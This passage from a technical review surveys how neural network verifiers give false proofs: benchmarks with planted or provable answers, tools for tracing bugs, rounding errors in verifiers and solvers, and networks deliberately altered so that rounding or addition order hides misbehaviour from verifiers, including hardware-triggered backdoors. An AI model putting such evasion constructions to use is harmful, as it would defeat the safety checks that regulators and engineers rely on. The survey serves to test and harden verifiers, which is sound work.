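Zhou and colleagues also added bugs to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT on purpose. One bug shrank the input box and all the intermediate bounds by a fixed share. The other discarded a random share of the new subproblems at each step of branch and bound. On the four models they tried, the first false proof appeared only when the bugs shrank the bounds by 26% to 50% or discarded 38% to 45% of the subproblems.

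This test is coarse. Shrinking the box by just over 2% is enough to exclude the planted counterexample, so a tool with a 10% error searches a region that doesn't contain it. The tool still reported no false proof, presumably because its bounds were too loose to finish the proof in time. The same bug might produce false proofs once the tool becomes faster.

The version of SoundnessBench in the 2026 competition is narrower than the original. According to Ladner and colleagues, it has two networks, one plain and one with shortcut connections between layers, built from fully connected layers, convolutions and ReLUs. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, chose these operations because most tools support them. The 2026 version therefore has no average pooling, Tanh or transformers, the three features on which the original exposed false proofs.

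### Logic puzzles as networks

The correct answers in SAT ReLU, a benchmark Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester designed for the competition, come from 3-SAT formulas. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "a or not-b or c", and it is satisfiable if some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. The benchmark has 50 satisfiable formulas and 50 unsatisfiable ones, with 2 to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable. Each formula becomes a network with one hidden layer, in which a satisfying assignment is a counterexample.

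The following encoding uses the same number of hidden neurons as the benchmark, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "a or not-b or c" becomes the neuron ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c), which is 1 when the clause fails and 0 when it holds. The first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of the clause neurons, so y₁ ≥ 1 means that every clause holds.

The network also accepts fractions, and setting every variable to 0.5 would satisfy every clause of every formula. To exclude such inputs, the property requires a second output, y₂, to be at most 0. This output is the sum of ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all variables x. Each term is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so only true-or-false inputs can satisfy the property.

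Rounding can't explain a wrong answer in this encoding. Even if a tool accepts values of y₂ up to 0.0001, every variable must lie within 0.0001 of 0 or 1. If the formula can't be satisfied, at least one clause then fails almost completely, and y₁ stays below 0.001, far from the required 1. Unlike the hidden counterexamples in SoundnessBench, the answers also don't depend on the strength of today's attacks.

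The organisers did not use these known answers to score the 2026 competition. Ladner and colleagues say they will explore using known answers as the ground truth in future.

### Properties that hold by construction

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriStress-GT, which generates networks that keep the same label throughout a given box of inputs. The right answer is always "unsat", meaning no counterexample exists, so the instances test how many true properties a tool can prove and whether it raises false alarms. The experiments used 225 instances built with nine methods.

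One method builds pairs of neurons that can't both be inactive. For a box centred on x₀, each pair computes

z₁ = γ + w·(x − x₀) and z₂ = γ − w·(x − x₀),

where γ is a small positive number. The two always add up to 2γ, so the larger one is at least γ. The network takes the larger value in each pair, and then uses the smallest of these as the score of the correct label. All other labels score 0. The correct label therefore wins by at least γ everywhere.

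The property has a two-line proof but is hard to prove by bound propagation. For example, with one input, x₀ = 0, w = 1, γ = 0.1 and the box [−1, 1], each of z₁ and z₂ ranges from −0.9 to 1.1, so a tool that treats them separately must allow for both ReLUs being 0. The interval bound on the absolute-value network was too loose for the same reason. Splitting at 0 is enough to prove the property for a single pair, but the benchmark has networks with up to 128 pairs and 100 inputs. PyRAT proved all 14 instances of this type, α,β-CROWN 13, NeuralSAT 6 and Marabou 2.

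Another method uses a MILP solver to find the smallest change per coordinate that lets some other label tie with the correct one. Troxell and colleagues call this distance the exact radius, r\*. Every input in a box with a smaller radius keeps the correct label, and they use boxes with radii up to 0.9999 r\*.

Across all 225 instances, Marabou raised five false alarms, NeuralSAT two and nnenum one, while α,β-CROWN and PyRAT raised none. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these to numerical tolerance. Boxes at 0.999 of r\* triggered false alarms in several tools. If r\* is 0.1, such a box ends 0.0001 short of a real tie, so a small tolerance can turn "unsat" into "sat".

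Some labels are more secure than others. For 31 instances, the MILP encoding is exact, but the solver that computes r\* also rounds and has tolerances, which matter most for the boxes closest to r\*. For another 22, built from polynomials, a proof would have to show that no part of the decision boundary enters the box. Troxell and colleagues instead searched for such a crossing from 50 random starting points and kept the instance if they found none. This is good evidence, but like a failed attack, it does not prove that no crossing exists. The remaining 172 instances come with proofs on paper.

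### The last condition in the list

Troxell and colleagues' 225 instances could not have revealed the most serious bug they found. They also used the exact-radius method to make boxes larger than r\*, each of which must contain a counterexample, and an open-source verifier wrongly returned "unsat" on some of them. They withhold the verifier's name because their paper was under anonymous review.

The fault was in how the tool combined conditions joined by "or", such as the nine ways a digit classifier can fail to be robust. A tool should return "sat" if any one of them is possible, and "unsat" only after ruling out all nine. An optional preliminary step in this tool checked the conditions one by one with a MILP solver and apparently returned only the last result. If an image of a 7 could be misclassified as a 1 but not as a 9, and 9 was checked last, the tool reported a proof of robustness.

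When the property holds, every condition is impossible, so returning the last result happens to give the right answer. A test suite containing only true properties would therefore never expose this bug. The bug would also stay hidden if a quick attack found the counterexample first, or if the last condition was possible. The developers accepted a fix that checks the result for every condition.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its cause

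A known answer shows that a tool is wrong, but a developer still has to find the mistake, often in a run involving thousands of neurons. DelBugV, a tool by Elsaleh and Katz, shrinks the network that triggered the error. It tries a simplification, runs the verifiers again, and keeps the change if the faulty tool still gives a wrong answer. It repeats this until no simplification works or time runs out.

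DelBugV's main simplification removes a layer of ReLUs while preserving the network's output at one input, the counterexample that one of the tools supplied. Elsaleh and Katz give an example with one input, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. At the input 5, the second hidden layer receives 4, 2 and −2, and the network outputs 5. DelBugV lets the first two values through unchanged and fixes the third at 0. The layer is then linear, so DelBugV can merge it with the output layer, which cuts the network from eight neurons to five. The new network still outputs 5 at the input 5, but its output can differ at other inputs. At the input 0, the original outputs 11 and the new one outputs 4.5.

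Elsaleh and Katz tested DelBugV on cases from the 2021 competition in which Marabou, NNV, nnenum and NeuralVerification.jl had contradicted one another. DelBugV shrank the networks by 96.8% on average. It can work with a single verifier if the fault is an invalid counterexample, but it needs a second tool as a reference if the fault is a false proof. A planted counterexample could replace that second tool. The simplification preserves the network's output at the chosen input, so the planted point remains a counterexample in the smaller network and "unsat" remains the wrong answer.

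ACT checks sampled runs against computed bounds, a method Ladner and colleagues attribute to a 2026 paper by Kaijie Liu and Yulei Sui. This finds errors earlier, during the calculation, so it can expose wrong bounds even if the final verdict is right. It needs no second tool or known answer. In the pooling example, a sampled output of 0.5 would contradict any bound that excluded it. The check can't detect mistakes made after the bounds are computed. A tool may compute every bound correctly and still discard subproblems or report only the last of nine conditions.

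Sampling also tests one network at a time. With *ConstraintFlow* (2024), developers instead write the rules for computing bounds in a special language, and a program checks each rule for every network up to a stated size. The check caught all the bugs its designers planted at random, such as a plus sign in place of a minus or a lower bound in place of an upper one, usually in under a second for basic operations. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) takes a similar approach and uses an SMT solver. Both check the rules as written in the special language, so a separate implementation of the same rule in a fast verifier can still contain a mistake.

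### Small networks and real ones

Zhou and colleagues defend their small synthetic networks by analogy with fuzzing, in which testers try to make a program fail by feeding it many artificial inputs, which need not resemble real ones. More tools also finish on small networks, and a timeout gives no evidence of whether a tool is sound. Even at this scale, α,β-CROWN in neuron-splitting mode proved only 17.5% of the ordinary instances on the networks with three convolutional layers.

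The bugs found so far support this argument, because errors such as a wrong stride or a mishandled list of conditions don't depend on the size of the network, and the same code runs on small and large networks. One of the fully connected test designs in SoundnessBench also has about two million weights, compared with about 13,000 parameters in each of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. The test networks' inputs are small, though, with 10 to 75 values, compared with about 150,000 for the VGG-16 image network in the competition.

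Other errors do depend on network size, so a suite of small networks could miss them. Rounding errors can build up over long sums and many layers, and code that divides work into batches for a graphics processor may contain faults that appear only when there is enough work to divide.

Coverage is the more immediate limit. SoundnessBench exposed the pooling bug because it happened to include pooling layers whose stride differed from the kernel size. A deployed network may use an operation or setting that no test network contains, and a clean result on the suite is then no evidence that the verifier handles it correctly. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding new architectures as verifiers begin to support them, and retraining the networks when a stronger attack appears. Developers can also apply the same training method to their own architecture to test the operations they plan to use.

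Passing such a suite doesn't establish a tool's error rate either. The planted counterexamples come in groups of up to ten per network, and the networks are not a random sample of those engineers want to verify. A tool with no false proofs on 206 instances could fail on every network that contains one unusual layer.

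## Rounding errors inside neural network verifiers

A verifier can correctly implement a correct algorithm and still report a false proof, because it computes in floating-point arithmetic. Suppose a neuron computes x + 2^24 − 2^24 for an input x in [0, 1]. In real arithmetic, the output is x, so its maximum is 1. A verifier that works in single precision and rounds to the nearest number rounds 2^24 + 1 to 2^24, so it computes an upper bound of 0 and reports a proof that the output stays below 0.5.

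The proof's conclusion is false for the real-valued function. It is true for a program that adds the terms in the same order in single precision, because that program also outputs 0, but false for one that computes 2^24 − 2^24 first. A sound tool therefore has to account for rounding in both its own calculation and the network's, as *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) points out. Most experiments test a verifier's claim by running the network, so their results mix the two sources of rounding error.

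### Tolerances in MILP solvers

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) introduced MIPVerify, the verifier in the two earliest studies. It turns the network and the property into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) and passes it to a solver such as Gurobi. In theory, this makes the verifier complete.

A common encoding of a ReLU, with input z between −M and M and output y, uses a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

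- y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z
- y ≤ M·a
- y ≤ z + M·(1 − a)

If a is 0, these constraints force y to be 0. If a is 1, they force y to equal z.

Solvers accept values of a that are within a small distance of a whole number, called the integrality tolerance. Suppose this tolerance is 0.00001 and M is 100,000. For z = −1 the ReLU should output 0, but the solver can set a = 0.00001, which allows any y up to 1, including values the network can't reach. The feasibility tolerance, which is the amount by which each constraint may be violated, has a similar effect. Both tolerances only add points, so on their own they cause false alarms.

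A false proof requires the solver to exclude a point that the network can reach. This can happen when a verifier treats an approximate maximum as exact. Before its main search, MIPVerify computes limits on the input of each ReLU and replaces the ReLU with 0 if its input is never positive. Suppose the true maximum is 0.0000005, but the solver stops once it is close enough and returns 0, so the verifier removes the neuron. If the next layer multiplies the neuron's output by ten million, the network's output can reach 5, yet the verifier can report a proof that it stays below 1.

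### False proofs on ordinary networks

Other researchers had already seen Reluplex and MIPVerify give occasional wrong answers when Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, began to search for them systematically. They trained small classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. For each test image, they worked in three steps:

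1. They dimmed the image until MIPVerify only just reported robustness, so that dimming it by a further ten-millionth made the proof fail.
2. They had the verifier find the permitted input at which the network came closest to changing its label.
3. They made random changes of about 0.0000002 to patches of that input, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, until the running network changed its label.

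Tests of 32 images from each of two datasets, on five implementations of convolution, refuted MIPVerify's claim in 82 of 320 cases. The fastest implementation, which also rounds the most, produced refutations in 32 of its 64 cases, and the other four produced them in 50 of 256.

These rates don't estimate how often MIPVerify is wrong in normal use, because the search placed every image at the edge of what the verifier would accept. Errors in verifiers with looser bounds are also harder to find this way. CROWN, an incomplete verifier based on bound propagation, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits but for none of the dimmed ones, so the dimmed digits couldn't expose a false proof.

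Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, left the test images unaltered and adjusted the radius, the distance within which the label must not change. For each image, they found an input that the network labelled differently, then ran the verifier with the radius set to exactly the distance between the two, so that certifying the network as robust was always an error. On an ordinarily trained digit classifier, a verifier using Gurobi made this error for 1,531 of 9,671 images, or 15.8%. When training forced all the hidden weights to be positive, the rate rose to 60.8%. β-CROWN, a predecessor of α,β-CROWN, made the error for 53 of 2,078 images on a much smaller network that also had positive weights.

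Some of these errors may come from computing the distance as the square root of a sum of squares, because rounding can make a point just outside the radius appear to be inside. Jin and colleagues repeated their experiments with a guaranteed upper limit on the distance, but only for linear classifiers, where the highest success rate on digits fell from 23.24% to 0.16%.

Murray tested a certifier at radii that people use in practice. It relies on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the network's scores can change per unit of change in the input. If the winning label leads by more than this constant times the radius, no input change within the radius can overturn it. The certifier computes with exact fractions, so any false proof must come from rounding in the network. On three ordinarily trained networks, a search found false proofs only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002.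 The standard radii for these networks are 0.141 to 0.3, where a search through ordinary 8-bit images found no false proofs. The search could have missed some, but the result suggests that rounding is a minor risk for networks that nobody has tampered with.

### Networks built to exploit rounding

*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes a small network with one input between 0 and 1. Its central neuron computes ω·b − ω + 1, where ω is at least 2^54 and b depends on the input. For half of the input range, b is 1, so the neuron outputs 1 and the network chooses the second of its two labels. If the solver effectively computes ω + 1 − ω, double precision rounds ω + 1 to ω, so the result is 0 and the network appears never to choose the second label.

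They tried 8,500 combinations of settings with each of three solvers, Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK. Every run produced a false proof. A few random tests would have refuted the proof, since half of all inputs are counterexamples. But when they added the same arithmetic to a digit classifier, the classifier still behaved normally on the test images. MIPVerify reported that a permitted change could cause an error on 4.38% of those images, when the true figure was 100%.

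They also ran four other tools, with little tuning:

| Tool | Small network | Digit classifier |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal | correct | could not read it |
| Neurify | false proof | false proofs on all 1,000 images |
| nnenum | false proof after a small change to the network | false proofs on 180 of 980 images, the rest undecided |
| RefinePoly | not tested | false proofs on 33 of 980 images, the rest undecided |

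Neurify's bounds included infinite and undefined values, so it may have had a separate bug. The RefinePoly result is more instructive because the tool combines DeepPoly, a bound-propagation method designed to be sound under rounding, with a MILP solver that has weaker protection against rounding errors. Even when DeepPoly's bounds are sound, errors in the solver can make the final verdict wrong.

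Zombori and colleagues propose a defence that randomly changes every weight by up to one part in a billion. This barely affects an ordinary network, but the two copies of ω no longer cancel. They leave a remainder of around ten million, which is far too large compared with the 1 for the solver to round away. About half the time the remainder is negative and permanently switches off the hidden behaviour. In a trial where the behaviour survived, MIPVerify found the violation on 98.3% of the images. The defence works against this one construction, and its designers expect that other constructions are possible.

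Jia and Rinard used a different calculation to get a wrong verdict from CROWN. They built a network in which one score is exactly 0 for every permitted input and the other is fixed at 0.0000001. CROWN multiplies the weights of several layers together in advance, while the running network applies them one layer at a time, so the two calculations round differently. An error larger than 0.0000001 in the first score is enough to change the label, and the pair found such errors on all five implementations. A safety margin on the scores would not help, because a later layer can multiply both the scores and the error by any factor.

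A verifier that uses exact arithmetic can still issue false certificates for a network that runs in floating point. Murray added a constant of one million to the values in one layer of the digit classifier and subtracted its effect in the next. This changes almost nothing in real arithmetic, but it makes the rounding errors in single precision about a million times larger. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the exact certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images at the standard radius. The search refuted 24 of those certificates. For similar networks trained on clothing and CIFAR-10 images, it refuted 204 (2.5%) and 370 (7.9%) of the certificates.

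Such constructions are a concern for a regulator that uses a verifier to decide whether to approve a supplier's network, but an engineer checking their own network has little reason to worry about them.

### How later tools fared

Most verifiers still ignore rounding errors, both in the network and in their own calculations. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among them. PyRAT is an exception, but only on CPUs, because its GPU version uses PyTorch, which gives no control over the direction of rounding.

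In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (July 2026), Tsao and Talbot ran several tools on nine instances of SAT ReLU, the benchmark of logic puzzles. They disabled the tools' initial attacks so that the proof code had to run. α,β-CROWN then gave false proofs on two satisfiable instances, and PyRAT did the same on both when run on a graphics processor. α,β-CROWN had made no mistakes on this benchmark in the 2025 competition, where it ran with attacks enabled and used a MILP solver.

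They attribute the errors to floating-point arithmetic but did not isolate the cause. Rounding is a plausible explanation. In the encoding described earlier, a satisfying assignment gives y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0, which are exactly the limits of the property (y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0). Even a tiny error in a bound can therefore exclude the counterexample. But a mistake in handling ties would have the same effect.

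Their other evidence, against Gurobi, is weaker. On a system of six equations with sines and cosines, Gurobi's solution lay outside another solver's guaranteed intervals for three of the six variables. The gaps were smaller than 10^−13, far too small to matter in most verification problems.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing certifies robustness by averaging a network's predictions over random noise. The user adds many samples of normally distributed noise to an input, runs the network on each noisy copy, and takes the most common label. If that label has a probability p above one half, and the noise has standard deviation σ, then no change smaller than

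σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the averaged label. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16. The user has to estimate p, typically from 100,000 samples, so the certificate comes with a small permitted chance of error, often 0.1%.

The attack by Jin and colleagues succeeded on up to 21.11% of digit images with the permitted chance set at 0.1%. They again measured distances in floating-point arithmetic, so the same doubt applies.

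*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) shows that rounding can make a randomized smoothing certificate false. Its example is a function of one number that outputs 1 if (x − a) + a equals x, and 0 otherwise, with a = 210/255. In real arithmetic, the two are always equal. In floating-point arithmetic, they are equal for practically every x produced by adding noise to a, but for only 46% of those produced by adding noise to 0. The majority label under noise is therefore 1 at a and 0 at 0. The standard formula certifies that this label stays the same within a radius of 1.26 around a, but it is different at 0, which is only 0.82 away.

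The theory assumes that adding noise to two nearby inputs produces largely the same values, so the network can't distinguish the inputs, but rounding leaves traces of the original. For most brightness values, there is another value at most two levels away that has less than a 99% chance of being able to produce the same noisy result. If an image has 1,536 such values, half the total for CIFAR-10, and each is changed this way, the chance that the altered image could have produced all the same noisy results is below 0.99^1536, or about two in ten million, so a network could in principle distinguish the two images almost every time.

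Voráček and Hein used this to construct a classifier with a certified radius of 3 on each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, although each image has a counterexample within a distance of 1. They also designed a sound version of the method that assumes only a source of fair coin flips. It takes almost no extra time when inputs are restricted to a fixed grid, such as images with 256 brightness levels. On the ordinary classifiers they tested, the sound certificates were very similar to the unsound ones, so they found no sign that the unsound method had been badly wrong in practice.

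### The remedies and what they cost

Jin and colleagues show that subtracting a fixed amount from the computed radius cannot safely correct for rounding error, because the error grows with the number of operations and the size of the values. For one linear classifier, the computed radius was off by about a thousand.

Outward rounding, which rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, adapts to the numbers involved. For the neuron that computes ω + 1 − ω with ω = 2^54, it gives limits of 0 and 4, because the next double-precision number above 2^54 is 2^54 + 4. This interval is loose but contains the right answer, 1. When Jin and colleagues computed the radii of random linear classifiers with outward rounding, their attack never succeeded.

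Guarding against rounding errors slows verifiers down. PyRAT has to keep switching the processor's rounding mode, and in the test by Tsao and Talbot its sound version finished one of nine instances within five minutes. Their own solver, JET, rounds outwards on a graphics processor and made no errors, but it finished only two.

The other drawback is that the intervals widen at every step, until the tool can prove very little. Murray measured this for GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors, and for a new Lipschitz-based certifier that adds a separate allowance for the network's rounding. The table shows the percentage of test images that the network labels correctly and each tool certifies, first without and then with an allowance for the network's single-precision rounding.

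| Dataset | GPUPoly, ignoring | GPUPoly, allowing | New certifier, ignoring | New certifier, allowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09 | 90.46 | 95.40 | 95.17 |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43 | 0.02 | 79.54 | 78.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26 | 0.02 | 35.95 | 16.96 |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 74.46 | 0.00 | 75.37 | 74.54 |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 54.54 | 0.00 | 71.25 | 68.33 |

GPUPoly does better if it analyses the network in double precision and allows for most, but not all, of the single-precision rounding, but it still loses most of its certificates on three of the five datasets. Neither tool loses any certificates for a network that runs in double precision. At half precision, which has only 11 significant binary digits, neither tool certifies anything.

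Outward rounding also has to match the way the network runs. Slides from the car-parts maker Continental (2026) give the example of summing 1, 1 and 2^53. Adding the ones first gives exactly 2^53 + 2, so a tool that uses this order has nothing to round. A network that adds the ones to 2^53 one at a time gets 2^53, which is outside the tool's interval. Continental announces two verifiers in the slides that allow for different orders.

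For verifiers that rely on a linear or MILP solver, a safe bound repairs the solver's answer afterwards. Take the problem of minimising x subject to 3x ≥ 1, with x between 0 and 1. For any multiplier m ≥ 0,

x = m·3x + (1 − 3m)·x ≥ m + (smallest value of (1 − 3m)·x on [0, 1]).

The best multiplier is 1/3, which gives the true minimum of 1/3. Suppose the solver returns m = 0.334 and also reports 0.334 as the minimum, which is too high. The last term is then −0.002, so the safe bound is 0.332. This is slightly low but valid, as the bound would be for any other multiplier. The tool can therefore use the solver's multiplier as it is and only has to round this one short calculation downwards. Jia and Rinard recommend a MILP solver built on such techniques, but the verifier must also round safely when it translates the network into constraints.

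Exact fractions avoid rounding, but their numerators and denominators keep growing. Murray reports that computing the Lipschitz bounds for a CIFAR-10 network takes tens of hours with exact fractions and 19.5 seconds in double precision with careful error tracking. Exact arithmetic is more practical for checking a finished proof certificate than for finding the proof. It also doesn't address rounding in the network's own computations.

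A MILP encoding can instead include the network's rounding by enclosing each rounded result in an interval of real numbers, as the 2024 tool FMIPVerify does. Its tests used images shrunk to seven by seven pixels and networks about a tenth the size of those in the table above.

Jia and Rinard also suggest changing the network so that the verifier has no rounding error to model. If every weight and every neuron's value is a multiple of a fixed step, every product is a multiple of a known amount. As long as that amount is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result on any machine. The verifier and the network then compute the same function, but engineers have to train the network for this format from the start, and researchers have studied such training much less than ordinary training.

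## Networks that behave differently once deployed

A verifier normally analyses an ONNX file, which leaves out much of the deployment environment, including the order in which the machine adds the terms of each sum. Cordeiro and colleagues call the mismatch between the file and the running program the "implementation gap". They note that most publications on neural network verification implicitly assume that a guarantee about the file also holds for the running program. The gap remains even if the verifier itself makes no rounding errors.

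### Two functions and two problems

Szász and colleagues treat the network file and the running program as two different functions. The file represents f(x), the network as a function on real numbers, written so that the property holds when f(x) ≥ 0. The running program is represented by r(x; E), the same network run in a deployment environment E. If E always adds numbers in the same order, r(x; E) is a single output. On many machines the order changes from run to run, so they define r(x; E) as the set of all outputs with probability above zero.

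This gives two verification problems for a set C of permitted inputs:

- The theoretical problem is to prove that f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in C.
- The deployed problem is to prove that z ≥ 0 for every z in r(x; E) and every x in C that the number format can represent.

A verifier is theoretically sound if its proofs are always correct for the first problem, and practically sound if they are always correct for the second.

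A proof of one property doesn't establish the other. The deployed network can satisfy a property that f violates, because rounding can turn a slightly negative output into 0, or because the only counterexamples lie between representable inputs. The opposite case is more dangerous. Suppose a neuron adds 512 ones, ω and −ω in double precision, where ω = 2^53. The next representable number after ω is ω + 2, so ω + 1 rounds back to ω. The exact sum is 512, but the machine's answer depends on the order:

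- If it adds the ones first, it gets 512, then exactly ω + 512, and finally 512.
- If it starts with ω, adding 1 leaves the total at ω. This happens 512 times, so subtracting ω at the end gives 0.

The statement "the output is at least 1" is therefore true of f and false of a machine that starts with ω.

### Intervals and the order of addition

Outward rounding protects a verifier against its own rounding errors. Szász and colleagues show in three propositions how far that protection extends to the deployed network.

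According to Proposition 6.1, an interval computed by adding in a given order contains both the exact sum and the floating-point result of adding in that order. At each step the verifier rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, so the machine's result can't fall outside them. The interval is therefore valid for the deployed network if the environment uses a single known order and the verifier follows it. If the order varies, the lower limit is still safe as long as the verifier follows the order that produces the lowest output.

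Proposition 6.2 shows that the interval can be wrong if the verifier follows some other order. The proof uses the sum of 1, 1 and ω, also used in Continental's slides. The failure is more extreme in the sum with 512 ones. A verifier that adds the ones first never has to round, so it gets the interval [512, 512], which excludes the possible output 0. If it starts with ω instead, each 1 leaves the lower limit at ω and raises the upper limit by 2, and the final interval is [0, 1024]. When the verifier adds from left to right and leaves −ω until last, its interval includes 0 only if ω comes first or second among the other 513 terms.

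Proposition 6.3 shows that sorting the terms from largest to smallest does not always give the lowest result. With ω and three copies of 1.25, this order gives ω + 2, then ω + 4, then ω + 6, while adding the small numbers first gives 3.75 and then ω + 4. Sorting from smallest to largest can also fail. For 1, 1 and ω, it gives ω + 2, but the lowest result is ω. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the lowest result is NP-hard in general.

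A practically sound verifier only needs a bound that holds for every order of addition, not the lowest result itself, and a standard error bound provides one with little computation. For n terms added in any order, the rounding error is at most about n·u·S, where S is the sum of the terms' absolute values and u is 2^−53 in double precision. For the sum with 512 ones, this comes to just over 1,000, so the result must lie between roughly −500 and 1,500. That range is loose but includes both 0 and 512. Murray's certifier, which lost few certificates on most of the image models in the previous section, uses the same standard model of rounding error.

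### Altered networks and the verifiers that missed them

To test verifiers in practice, Szász and colleagues altered a digit classifier trained to be robust to changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. They added a neuron whose value depends on the environment rather than the image, and connected it so that the network shifts every label by one when the neuron takes a particular value. In one of their four attacks, the neuron's value depends on the number format. In the other three, Order1 to Order3, it depends on the order of addition, and Order3 uses the sum with 512 ones.

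The order-based networks were tested in two software libraries, PyTorch and Flux, on an ordinary processor (CPU) and a graphics processor (GPU), with either one or ten images at a time. In each of these eight settings, a network's accuracy was either 98.11% or 0.11%. (The lower figure isn't zero because the shift corrects a few images that the original network mislabelled.) Changing only the number of images per batch could switch a network from one accuracy to the other. With PyTorch on the GPU, the Order1 network scored 0.11% on single images and 98.11% on batches of ten, so an engineer who tested it only in batches of ten would have missed the failure.

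Szász and colleagues then gave the networks to eight verifiers in ten configurations, using the first 100 test images.

| Attack | Real-valued network | Where it misbehaved | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | normal | 32-bit format | 10 of 10 |
| Order1 | misbehaves | 5 of 8 settings | 0 of 10 |
| Order2 | normal | 1 of 8 settings | 6 of 10 |
| Order3 | normal | 0 of 8 settings | 10 of 10 |

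A verifier that missed an attack typically reported 94% to 97% of the images as robust, the same as for the unaltered classifier.

The second column explains much of this pattern. In the Order1 network, the exact value of the added neuron triggers the shift, so f itself mislabels the images and a theoretically sound verifier has to detect this. In Order2 and Order3, f behaves normally, so the verifiers' proofs are true of f and false only for some deployments. The precision attack includes one exception. Szász and colleagues ran the 32-bit configuration of β-CROWN on a version of the network that misbehaves in 64-bit arithmetic, where the added neuron has its exact value. β-CROWN's proofs were therefore false for f as well, which makes this an ordinary rounding error in the verifier.

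The related tools DeepPoly, DeepZ, RefinePoly and RefineZono caught Order2. Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, saying the tools either used wider intervals or happened to add numbers in a helpful order.

Order3 did not misbehave in any of the eight settings. Szász and colleagues argue that verifiers should catch it anyway, because it is very hard to list every order that a complex environment might use. This is a reasonable demand on a tool that is supposed to cover every environment, though an engineer with one fixed machine may never encounter the problem.

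### What "floating-point sound" means

Developers who say their tools are sound for floating-point arithmetic don't all mean the same thing. PyRAT's entry in the 2025 competition report by Kaulen and colleagues says that the tool maintains "floating-point soundness". *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) says that the tool rounds so that its range contains the real-number result. This is theoretical soundness, so it gives no guarantee about a program that adds in a different order.

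DeepPoly and DeepZ go further by widening each interval to allow for rounding in the deployed network. Szász and colleagues prove that DeepZ's method isn't enough if the order of additions can change. Their example adds nine ones to ω. If the verifier adds the ones first, its allowance comes to about 4, but a machine that starts with ω loses all nine ones to rounding. The allowance covers the roundings in the verifier's order, and another order can round large numbers far more often.

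The strongest claim of soundness is for GPUPoly, the version of DeepPoly for graphics processors. In *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020) state that it captures "all results possible under different rounding modes and orders of execution". Szász and colleagues say they know of no method that is sound when the order varies, despite explicit claims to the contrary, but they did not test GPUPoly. Even if its claim is right, allowing for rounding can greatly reduce what GPUPoly certifies. In Murray's comparison, it lost nearly all its certificates on four of the five image models when it allowed for single-precision rounding.

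### What happens to ordinary networks

Szász and colleagues built their networks to fail, and they admit that the very large weights make the alterations "quite obvious to detect". Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, didn't need such weights to make standard image models label chosen images differently on different GPUs, and the models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. A buyer who distrusts the supplier therefore can't rely on looking for strange weights.

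When nobody has tampered with a network, its output scores often vary between platforms or runs, but the label it assigns rarely changes. Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023) ran ordinary image classifiers on 75 hardware platforms for *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*. The same model and image produced up to 26 different sets of output scores. Each of the 64 CPU platforms gave the same result on every run, but 39 of 99 GPU outputs varied between runs.

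Schlögl and colleagues traced the differences on CPUs to the number of cores and to how many numbers the processor handles at once. On GPUs, the main cause was the choice of convolution algorithm. The software times each algorithm once, just before the first run, and picks the fastest, so a brief delay elsewhere in the computer can change the choice. On one GPU, 33 runs with the same model and image gave four different results. The labels rarely changed, so the variation doesn't show up in a model's measured accuracy.

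Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, searched for the order of addition that most harms graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph. Their models labelled an average of 405 of 500 nodes correctly whether the order was fixed or varied, and 402 with the most harmful order found for each input. The drop was larger on inputs that an attack had already pushed towards the boundary between two labels, from 326 to 309 in one test. They assumed that any order is possible, which may not be true of a real GPU. But they also found that running other work on the same GPU could reliably change some labels, and this can happen by accident on shared cloud machines.

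Whether a numerical difference changes a network's answer depends on the margin, the winning label's lead over the next one. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) makes this point about medical images, where a difference is harmless if the margin is large and becomes visible only when it changes the leading answer. Shanmugavelu and colleagues likewise found that no order of operations could change the label of an input far enough from the decision boundary.

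Test images usually have comfortable margins, but a robustness proof must also cover the worst input in a region. If a verifier certifies the largest radius it can, that input may have almost no margin left. Rare label changes on test images are therefore weak evidence that such a proof is safe. Verifiers with looser bounds leave more margin. Murray points out that rounding can refute a Lipschitz certificate only if it exceeds both the slack in the check and the amount by which the check overestimates the network's sensitivity.

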